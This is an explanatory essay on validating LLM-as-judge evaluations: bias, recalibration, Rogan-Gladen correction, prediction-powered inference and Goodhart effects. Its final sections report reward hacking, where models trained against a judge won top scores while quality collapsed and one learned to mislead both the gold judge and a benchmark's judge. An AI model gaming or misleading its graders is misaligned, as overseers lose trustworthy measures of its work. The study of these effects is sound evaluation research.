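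*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies a correction of this kind. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, seven of the eleven models still favoured themselves by a statistically significant amount. The correction also changed which models looked most biased. When grading code, Qwen2.5-72B went from third-least to most biased.

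A developer therefore can't measure a judge's self-preference on maths and assume it is the same elsewhere. Removing self-preference also doesn't make the judge accurate. In the example above, the judge still picks the wrong answer in 38% of cases when it didn't write that answer itself.

Judges' preference for their own company's models can be very small when the question is clear. For SciIntBench, a test of whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, Meguimtsop and colleagues had three people label 1,000 responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.80 to 0.92 between a judge and an individual person, and 0.85 to 0.89 between two people. To look for favouritism, the researchers compared two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on all the responses. GPT-5.5 found more refusals than Claude did, by 1.0 percentage point for OpenAI's models and 0.1 points for Anthropic's. Favouritism could therefore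 account for at most about 0.9 points, and we can't tell from the comparison which judge is responsible.

### Mistakes that the judge shares

A model barred from grading its own work can still favour models from the same developer, which are often trained on similar data. *Who Judges Matters* cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, in one case even with a rubric. It also cites research linking self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. If so, a judge could favour a model from another company whose writing resembles its own.

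*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the idea from shared style to shared mistakes. It measures how similar two models are by how much more their errors overlap than their accuracy alone would produce. If two models each get 20% of a set of questions wrong and their errors are independent, the second will be wrong on about 20% of the questions the first gets wrong. If it is wrong on 60% of them, the two have much the same gaps in their knowledge. The study found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes have become more alike as models have become more capable.

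This bias is harder to notice than a judge's preference for a certain style. If the judge and the model both treat a repealed statute as still in force, the judge will not flag the error in a memorandum that relies on it. Asking the judge to explain its verdict will not help, because the explanation will rely on the same error.

The comparison with the balance board fails a second time here, because a judge may have been trained on the same text as the model it grades, or even on that model's answers. The board has no such connection to the person standing on it. When judge and model are connected in this way, the judge's error depends on which model it is grading, so a developer who has checked it on three models has not measured its error on a fourth.

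The board's error also depends on the person's weight, as the calculations for light and heavy people showed. But the board measures weight, so a therapist can see at once when a patient is lighter than anyone in the validation study. A developer can't directly measure how much a judge has in common with the model it grades, and companies seldom publish enough detail about their training data to work it out. The developer can only estimate it from the two models' answers, for instance by comparing their mistakes on questions with known answers.

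An average over many models can hide the problem. If a judge agrees with experts on 92% of the answers from nine models and on 72% of those from a tenth, its overall agreement is still 90%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly warns that accuracy against human preferences can conceal differences in what judges prefer. Three of the four judges it compared had a bias related to answer length, and the judges also differed in how much they preferred answers with content that the competing answer lacked. The developer should therefore report agreement separately for each model, and for long and short answers.

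### Other languages and subjects

A judge that works well in one language may work differently in another. In Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, rewording the instructions changed the judges' order more often in English than in Portuguese. This result is about stability, not accuracy, but it shows that a developer can't assume English is the easier case. When Hisada's team adapted HealthBench for Japan, they collected new human judgements to check their grader instead of relying on the original validation.

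Planting errors is a fairly direct way to test whether a judge works as well in another language. Suppose a developer puts the same 50 factual mistakes into English answers and into careful Swahili translations of those answers. If the judge finds 45 in English and 30 in Swahili, the difference can't come from the difficulty of the mistakes, because they are identical. The developer would also need to test unaltered answers in both languages, in case the judge flags errors more often in one of them regardless of whether they are there. The test would not show whether the judge can assess natural Swahili writing, which may differ from translated text.

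Validation evidence often covers some subjects better than others, and a single agreement figure can hide this. Zhang and Coston had their judge assess risk-prediction programs for child welfare, healthcare and employment. In their first round, they checked the judge's verdicts on Claude models in all three fields, but on OpenAI models only in child welfare. The evidence supporting its verdicts on OpenAI models' healthcare programs therefore came from child welfare programs or from Claude models. The judge's verdicts on whether a Claude model claimed to have predicted the right quantity matched the researcher's in 96% of child welfare responses, 91% of healthcare responses and all the employment responses. Those differences may be partly chance, since there were only 54 healthcare responses and 54 employment responses.

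Validating the judge in a new field also requires verdicts from experts in that field. Physicians' verdicts can't show whether the judge correctly assesses work on employment data. Even within medicine, the judge's measured performance on the Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus depended on which of two groups of physicians it was compared with.

### Rechecking a judge for newer models

New models can make a validation out of date within weeks. Zhang and Coston collected responses from six models in mid-August 2026. At the end of September they added five newer ones and checked their judge again before relying on it. They had already used Claude Sonnet 5 in the new check when Sonnet 5.5 replaced it, so they labelled another 21 responses from Sonnet 5.5.

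The programs had to account for the effect of past decisions on the outcomes in the data. For example, a family that received help after a call to a child welfare hotline may be less likely to be reported again, and a program that ignores this may rate such families as low-risk even without help. The table shows how often the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the researcher on three questions, with kappa in brackets. For the older models, kappa is a range because the researchers calculated it separately by company and field.

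| Question | Six older models | Five newer models | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program predict the right quantity? | 100% (1.00) | 99% (0.95) | 100% (1.00) |
| Does the explanation mention the trap? | 93% (0.81–0.89) | 90% (0.53) | 95% (0) |
| Does the response claim to have predicted the right quantity? | 96% (0.82–1.00) | 88% (0.76) | 76% (0.43) |

The judge's verdicts on the programs remained reliable, and the study's main conclusions depend on these verdicts. On the second question, agreement hardly changed, but kappa fell sharply, mainly because the newer models mention the trap in most responses, which raises the agreement expected by chance. On the third question, agreement fell by more than chance would easily explain. The judge therefore seems to have become less accurate on that question, although its version and instructions were the same.

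In the first round, the researchers required a kappa of at least 0.8, and the judge met this standard on every question. With the newer models, it fell short on several. Zhang and Coston kept the judge after also considering how common each label was and the kinds of disagreement. Keeping it is defensible for the second question, where kappa is misleading, but less so for the third. The study's figures on how often newer models make misleading claims depend partly on those verdicts, so they are less certain than its figures on the programs.

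Better models also make a judge harder to validate, because they produce fewer failures for it to find. On the main child welfare data, the judge rated the explanation accurate in 1,049 of the newer models' 1,050 responses. But it had missed all three inaccurate explanations in the 105 responses that the researcher labelled by hand. At the same rate, 1,050 responses would contain about 30 inaccurate explanations. That estimate rests on only three cases, so the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 85, but even 6 is more than the one the judge found.

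The older models made many more such mistakes, and the judge detected most of them. A developer could keep those mistakes as a permanent test set, but they may be cruder than the ones newer models make. Somebody still has to read some of each new model's responses, preferably including ones chosen because they look doubtful.

A small check can reveal a large drop in agreement, but it can't rule out a modest one. With Sonnet 5.5, the judge agreed with the researcher on 16 of 21 responses to the third question, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 89%. Even if it had agreed on all 21, the true agreement rate could have been as low as about 85%.

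## Correcting the cheap measure with a few expensive ones

A proxy with a large error can still be useful if its user knows the error and it stays the same. To find the error, the user measures a small sample, called a calibration set, with both the proxy and the reference. For a balance board, the set consists of some recordings made simultaneously with the board and a force plate. For an automated grader, it consists of some answers that experts have also graded.

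### Twelve boards under a pendulum

Leach and colleagues worked out such a correction by rocking a pendulum on a balance board that sat on a force plate. They released the pendulum from angles of 2, 4 and 6 degrees. They also set its weight at three heights, which varied the rocking between 0.4 and 0.6 cycles per second. They ran all nine combinations in both directions on 12 boards, ten of them new, for 216 trials.

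The board's centre of pressure typically differed from the plate's by 2 to 6 mm. The error grew with the size of the sway and, in the front-to-back direction, with its speed. Most of the error arose because the boards measured every movement as about 10% larger than it was. When the plate recorded a shift of 30 mm, a board recorded about 33 mm.

Leach and colleagues fitted a straight line to each board's positions against the plate's, then used its slope to scale the board's readings down. The typical position error fell to between 0.5 and 2 mm. The average error in measures such as sway range and speed fell from 10.5% to 0.05%. (The paper prints these errors as negative numbers because it subtracts the board's value from the plate's, but the boards read too high.)

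The average error of 0.05% is weak evidence that the correction works, because the researchers calculated each slope from the same trials that they then corrected. That makes the average error almost zero whether or not the correction would work on new trials. The spread of the remaining errors is better evidence. Their standard deviation was only 0.3 to 0.6%, so one number per board and direction was enough for every angle and height they tried.

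The slopes also varied little between boards, from 1.084 to 1.099 front to back and from 1.093 to 1.111 side to side. Leach and colleagues therefore recommend their average slopes, 1.088 and 1.098, for any board, and a clinic without a force plate could use them. These averages are slightly lower than the 1.096 and 1.108 that the paper's error figures imply, so if a clinic divided by the averages, its pendulum readings would still be nearly 1% too high.

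The correction is less certain to work for people. When Huurnink's team tested people standing on one leg with their eyes open, the board's reading of the average sway distance was only 3.5% too high. Dividing that reading by 1.09 would make it 5% too low, so the correction would increase the error. The pendulum swayed much further than people usually do, and most of its weight was at the base. Leach and colleagues want tests on people before anyone relies on the board alone.

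Part of the pendulum error may come from the distance assumed between the front and back sensors rather than from the boards themselves. Leach and colleagues give this distance as 238 mm, while Bartlett and colleagues give 228 mm. If the shorter distance is right, using the longer one exaggerates front-to-back sway by 4%, nearly half of the error in that direction. Calibration corrects this mistake even if nobody notices it, but the resulting slope will be wrong for a laboratory whose software uses the other distance.

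Dividing by a slope cannot remove noise either. Noise lengthens a steady person's measured path by a larger percentage than an unsteady person's, so no single slope corrects both.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader that marks answers right or wrong can make two kinds of mistake, so describing its error takes two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

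Suppose an LLM judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it grades 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really right | 40 | 60 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 36 | 54 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 18 | 12 |
| Raw score | 54% | 66% |

Both raw scores are too high, and the gap between the models has shrunk from 20 points to 12. In general:

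raw score = sensitivity × true score + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true score)

Solving this for the true score gives the correction:

corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Model A this is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.24/0.6 = 40%, and for Model B it is 0.36/0.6 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

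The direction of the bias depends on the model's true score. This judge overstates any true score below 75% and understates any above it, so a model that is right 90% of the time gets a raw score of 84%. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every raw score would therefore not correct the bias.

The denominator measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. If it is zero, the raw score contains no information about the true score. The judge that rated all 105 of Zhang and Coston's hand-labelled explanations accurate had a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 on that sample, so the formula divides by zero.

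Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 repetitions, the raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

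### A judge whose error depends on the model

The formula assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. Suppose that Model B's mistakes are more plausible than Model A's, and the judge rejects only half of them. It now accepts 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a raw score of 74%. A developer who still uses a specificity of 0.7 gets (0.74 − 0.3)/0.6 = 73%, although the true score is 60%.

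An error like this can reverse a ranking. If a third model with equally plausible mistakes is right only 50% of the time, its raw score is 70% and its corrected score is 67%. It would rank above a model that is right 60% of the time but whose mistakes are more obvious.

Judges' errors do vary with the model they grade. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers by Claude Opus 4 with those of other models. The judge agreed with 74% of the human votes that preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude, but with only 50% of those that preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each figure rests on only about 20 votes, so chance could explain the difference, but a developer with a calibration set of that size couldn't tell whether it did.

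The safest solution is to have experts label some answers from every model in the comparison. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial alternative. This method builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between parts of the data, but someone still has to determine those rates.

### The margin of error after correction

A corrected score is uncertain because the raw score comes from a limited number of answers, and because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. The approximate 95% margin is:

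margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*w* + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*r*] / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *p* is the raw score on *n* answers, *t* is the corrected score, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* is the specificity. The calibration set contains *r* right and *w* wrong answers. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly for small samples.

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the part with *n*, and experts have to label more answers to shrink the other two. The final division then enlarges whatever remains, by a factor of 1.7 for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

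Suppose experts grade 200 of Model B's answers, marking 120 right and 80 wrong, and the judge grades a very large number of others. Correcting the judge's score with the experts' labels gives a margin of error of 8.6 percentage points. Reporting the experts' 60% would give a margin of 6.8 points, so the corrected score is less precise than the experts' labels alone.

Lee and colleagues derive when the correction does better than the experts' labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the correction helps only for models with a true score between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

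The paper's example of a label budget is too optimistic. According to the paper, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide for a raw score of 30% and the same sensitivity and specificity as above. By the paper's formula, 200 labels give a width of 13 points, and reaching 10 takes about 360. That number is unusually low because a raw score of 30% corresponds to a true score of zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. For Model B, a 10-point interval takes about 590 labels.

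### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula wastes information. It uses the expert labels only to measure the judge's error rates, although a random sample of labelled answers also gives a direct estimate of the model's score. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average error on the labelled answers

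In the example with 200 labels, the judge accepts 108 of the 120 right answers and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, for a total of 132, or 66%. The experts accept 60%, so the judge's average error is 6 points. If the judge's score on the other answers is also 66%, the estimate is 66 − 6 = 60%.

A tuned version gives the judge more or less weight depending on its quality:

estimate = experts' average + weight × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

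Suppose the experts accept 63% of the labelled answers. The judge accepts 68% of those and 66% of the rest, which suggests the labelled answers were slightly easier than average. With the best weight for this judge, about 0.64, the estimate is 63 + 0.64 × (66 − 68) = 61.7%. If the judge were useless, its weight would be zero and the estimate would stay at the experts' 63%.

For Model B, the formulas give these margins and label budgets:

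| Method | Margin with 200 labels (percentage points) | Labels for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 8.6 | 590 |
| Experts' labels alone | 6.8 | 370 |
| PPI | 5.8 | 270 |
| Tuned PPI | 5.3 | 230 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with many labels, PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, the difference in precision was largest for poor judges. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI.

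PPI gains its precision by making a stronger assumption, that the labelled answers resemble the rest. If a developer has labelled only Model A's answers, the judge's average error on them is 54 − 40 = 14 points. Subtracting 14 from Model B's raw score of 66% gives 52%, but the true score is 60%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, so the Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula because developers often collect labels once and reuse them as new models appear.

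PPI is the better method if experts label a random sample of the answers under test. A developer who reuses old labels, or deliberately adds failures to the calibration set, needs the Rogan-Gladen correction and must assume that the new wrong answers are as easy to spot as the labelled ones. If the judge's specificity has changed, neither method can correct for it without new labels.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real votes for three pairs of models, with 41 to 49 labels per pair. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with tuned PPI. The usual formula, applied to the same votes without any judge, gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The judges matched people's preferences so poorly that even the best method gave no narrower intervals than the votes alone.

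### Fifteen labels

The formulas for margins of error are approximations that become unreliable with few labels. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the Rogan-Gladen estimate itself was noticeably biased with only 20 labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a study by Eyre and Madras that found PPI with very few labels can do worse than ordinary statistics on the labels alone.

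Arawjo's software, evalstats, therefore refuses to report PPI results with fewer than 15 expert labels for each system being compared, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The floor of 15 is a judgement informed by simulations, not a mathematical threshold. It also doesn't promise a useful answer. Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels the judge makes the experts' labels worth:

effective labels = labels / [1 − *ρ*² × (1 − labels/all answers)]

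Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. With 1,000 answers and a *ρ*² of 0.4, combining 15 expert labels with the judge's scores gives about the same precision as 25 expert labels alone. The margin of error is then about 20 percentage points for a model that is right half the time. Thirty labels give the precision of 49, and the margin falls to 14 points. With so few labels, a developer can detect a very large difference between models, but not the few points that usually separate the leading ones.

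Arawjo advises against using a judge whose *ρ*² is below 0.2 and suggests aiming for at least 0.4, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 for yes-or-no grading. The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In one set of simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. For five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9. This happens because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so a small bias easily looks like a real difference.

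Perfect agreement on a small sample causes a different problem. If the judge matches the experts on all 30 labelled answers, PPI treats the judge as perfect, although it could still be wrong on nearly 10% of answers. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to the labelled set, one the judge wrongly accepts and one it wrongly rejects.

The labelled answers must also not be used to design the judge. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt after seeing where it went wrong on them, the judge has been fitted to those answers. Its error on them will then be smaller than its error on the rest, so the correction will be too small.

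### A judge that likes long answers

Arawjo illustrates the method with an invented student who wants to know whether new style rules improve an AI system's written feedback. A judge scores 60 pieces of feedback written with the rules and 60 without, each out of 25. The scores show practically no difference between the two groups. The student then grades 15 pieces from each group by hand, and the judge's scores agree well with these grades (an intraclass correlation of 0.83). But after PPI correction, the feedback written with the rules is better by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.3.

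The data are artificial. Arawjo built in a true improvement of 1.5 points and a judge that scores longer feedback higher. The style rules made the feedback shorter, so the two effects almost cancelled in the judge's scores. PPI recovered the improvement without the student having to discover the judge's bias toward length, because the student had labelled feedback of both kinds.

A developer who suspects such a preference might correct for length directly to avoid paying for the labels, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can fail. In a set of machine-written summaries, people also gave longer summaries higher scores (a correlation of 0.79), and removing the effect of length made the judge worse at finding the best ones. On a set of chatbot answers, the correction lowered the share of the top two answers that the judge found from 58% to 52%. GPT-4 supplied the reference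 ranking for those answers, so the drop may partly reflect GPT-4's own bias toward detail. The correction did help on a third set, where length was unrelated to quality.

Without expert labels, the developer can't tell whether the judge is rewarding padding or useful detail, because its scores rise with length in either case.

### At best half the labels

How many expert labels can a judge save? For yes-or-no grading, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an upper limit:

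savings factor ≤ 1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

For the example judge and Model B, *ρ*² is 0.385 and the limit is 1.6, which matches the fall from 370 labels to 230. Running the judge on more answers cannot raise the limit.

Their main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades is right, *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5. The savings factor is then at most 2, so the developer still needs at least half as many expert labels as without a judge. GDPval takes roughly 2,000 expert hours per model, so at least 1,000 would still be needed.

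The theorem has several conditions:

- The expert's verdict and the judge's are both yes or no.
- The experts label a random sample of the answers.
- The correction is unbiased, so it gives the right score on average whatever the judge's error rates are.
- It uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions or answers.

Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but only for PPI. They also show that the limit is higher for better judges, for example 4 instead of 2 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

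The same judge becomes less useful as models improve. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it agrees with the experts on 82% of Model B's answers, far more often than Model B is right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, agreement rises to 88%, but *ρ*² falls to 0.24 and the savings factor drops to 1.3.

A judge can agree with experts often and still not reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the experts on 82% of the answers, and its raw score is exactly correct. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so the developer needs as many expert labels to confirm the score as they would without a judge.

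High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either, because it doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. Even with 95% agreement on every model, a judge could rank two models in the wrong order if they are less than 10 points apart. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. If every model correctly answers all the questions the judge answers correctly, then the more of the judge's mistakes a model avoids, the more often the judge marks it wrong.

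In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the best possible savings with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of 2 in every case but one, in which the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The judges date from 2024. Current judges are far better, but so are the models they grade, and the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

The most promising way around the limit is to find tasks where checking the work is much easier than doing it, such as checking the cases cited in a legal memorandum. Dorner and colleagues also mention training a specialised grader and sampling different kinds of questions separately, although the latter rarely gained more than a factor of 2 in their tests. A balance board has no such limit, because its accuracy in measuring force doesn't depend on whether anyone could balance better than the person standing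 on it.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments began to publish guidance on automated grading in 2026. NIST, the US national standards institute, invited comments until 31 March on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, NAAIMES, an international network of public AI institutes, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States.

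NAAIMES tells evaluators to validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample. It suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring how well they agree, and applying techniques such as PPI. It says evaluators should report results with standard errors or confidence intervals, and keep logs from both the judge and the tested model, along with the model versions, prompts and settings. It also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily.

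It sets no minimum number of labels and no acceptable error rate for a judge, and it doesn't explain that PPI needs a random sample of the answers under test. An evaluator could follow it using only 15 labels of an older model's answers and confidently publish a wrong correction.

Arawjo's checklist is more specific. Researchers should report how they chose the items for labelling, who labelled them, how well the labellers agreed, and how they kept the labelled items separate from those used to design the judge. They should also report the correlation between judge and experts for each system compared, the correction method, and the effective number of labels. Readers can then see whether a narrow confidence interval rests on a few hundred expert labels or a few dozen.

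## What happens when the score becomes the target

A validation study compares a proxy with its reference on performances that nobody has adapted to the proxy. Once people train for a high score or use the score to select work, the performances change, and the proxy's error can change too. This is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Practising on Wii Fit

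People who practise the Wii Fit balance games get better at the games. To find out whether their balance also improves, researchers need tests the participants haven't practised, such as the Berg Balance Scale or the timed up-and-go test, in which a person stands up, walks a short distance and sits down again.

The 2014 review *Using the Wii Fit as a tool for balance assessment and neurorehabilitation* found only three randomised trials of Wii Fit training. Older adults improved by an average of 0.7 standard deviations on the Berg scale in one trial, and by 0.5 to 3.8 standard deviations on independent tests in another. People with multiple sclerosis improved by only 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations. Most of the evidence was weaker, because three-quarters of the studies had trained ten people or fewer.

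The figure of 0.7 may be the Wii Fit group's own gain in standard deviations, not a comparison with untrained people. A later review, *The contribution of Nintendo Wii Fit series in the field of health*, reports that the Wii Fit group in that trial gained 3.55 points with a standard deviation of 5.03, and dividing the first number by the second also gives 0.7. A group that did traditional balance exercises gained 3.45 points.

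The later review also describes a 2015 trial by Naumann and colleagues that directly tested whether gains carry over. They divided 37 healthy young adults into three groups. One played Wii Fit, one trained on a different balance device and one did neither. After four weeks, both training groups scored higher on the games they had practised, but their sway in ordinary standing tests had not changed, and neither group had improved on the other's device.

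Other trials found real gains. Cone and colleagues randomly assigned 40 young adults to six weeks of Wii Fit or to no training. The Wii Fit group improved more in how far they could lean and how well they used their senses to balance. Jorgensen and colleagues trained older people for ten weeks, and their average time on the up-and-go test fell from 10.3 to 9.0 seconds. In *Efficacy of Wii-Fit on Static and Dynamic Balance*, a pilot trial, older veterans gained an average of six points on the Berg scale. *The contribution of Nintendo Wii Fit series in the field of health* counts 50 of 55 balance studies as positive, although many had no control group.

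People with poor balance also have more room to improve than healthy young adults. In *Motor Learning*, children with a coordination disorder played a ski slalom game 100 times and improved on all eight balance tasks outside the game. Children without the disorder improved on only two, mainly because many already had the maximum score on the rest.

Wii Fit training often improves balance, but a rise in the game score probably overstates the benefit. *Neural Correlates of Balance Skill Learning in Young and Older Individuals*, a meta-analysis of balance training in general, found that gains on unpractised tasks were about half as large as gains on practised ones. A therapist who set a cut-off for the game score from beginners' scores would therefore judge experienced players to be steadier than they are. The board's sensors still measure force as accurately as before, but practice has changed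 how the game score relates to balance.

### Selecting answers with an imperfect judge

AI developers can make a grader's score the target by generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest, by training a model to produce high-scoring answers, or by trying many versions of a system on a public benchmark. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) divides these methods similarly and warns against fitting a single law to all the evidence, because the experiments use different tasks and measures.

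Even simple selection makes an earlier validation out of date. In the Model B example, the judge accepts 54 of 60 right answers and 12 of 40 wrong ones. If the developer keeps only the 66 accepted answers, the share of right answers rises from 60% to 82%, but the judge's score for them is 100%. The judge rejected 70% of wrong answers in validation, but it rejects none here because the only wrong answers left are ones it accepted. Correcting the score with the old error rates would give an impossible 117%.

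Selecting answers by score can also help much less than a validation suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Picking the highest-scored answer to each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

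Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. A judge can get a good correlation by giving low scores to every answer to a hard question, but that doesn't help anyone choose between the answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were ties.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on one set of pairs, though some of those pairs were very easy. Landesberg used reference scores that came with the data, so the study doesn't directly show how well the choices would please people.

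### A gold model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on training against a proxy. It studied reward models, which are language models trained to output a score that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human preferences would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

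They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising.

The researchers measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *K*, which is zero for the original model and grows as its distribution of answers moves away from where it started. These formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

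best-of-*n*: gain = α√*K* − β*K*

reinforcement learning: gain = √*K* × (α − β log √*K*)

α describes the early improvement and β the later loss. Their values depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-*n*, *K* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the gain peaks when √*K* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | *K* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
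| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers would then be hardly better than choosing from four. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the proxy grew, while β shrank. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model didn't make the problem worse, since its gold score peaked at almost the same *K* as a smaller model's.

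Random error alone would not explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Selecting answers with higher scores would then still improve quality on average, though by less than the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer improves them.

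Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a developer could reach rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this formula, each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the score slightly less than the one before. If each comparison took an expert an hour, as in GDPval, going from 3,000 to 30,000 would take another 27,000 hours of expert time.

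### Current judges and human ratings

Developers now train leading models on the verdicts of LLM judges. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 as examples. It adds that none of their reports states whether the judge's scores were calibrated. A judge is calibrated if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested such judges with a design like Gao's. They trained smaller judges to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Before they used it for training, the largest judge that scored without reasoning first had an agreement of 0.88 with the gold judge (1 is perfect). The researchers then trained three language models against judges of this type. Most of the models eventually received the top score from the judge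 that trained them, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

Judges that reasoned before scoring gave a different result. One had a slightly lower agreement of 0.86, yet the gold scores of the models it trained kept rising. So agreement before training didn't predict what happened during training. The higher gold scores didn't reflect better work either. The best-scoring model had learned to mislead both the gold judge and the judge of a public benchmark.

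Human ratings show that training on an automated score can also bring real improvement. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people compared a model's answers from before and after such training. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%. A majority of the four LLM judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% and the original in 13.3%. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model's win rate was 71% with people and 75% with the judges, so the judges overstated its advantage only slightly. The sample was small, though, and the raters were not experts.

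Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tried to predict the benefit before any optimisation. They used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. Their formula has the same shape as Gao's for best-of-*n*:

gain in human rating ≈ *A*√*K* + *BK*

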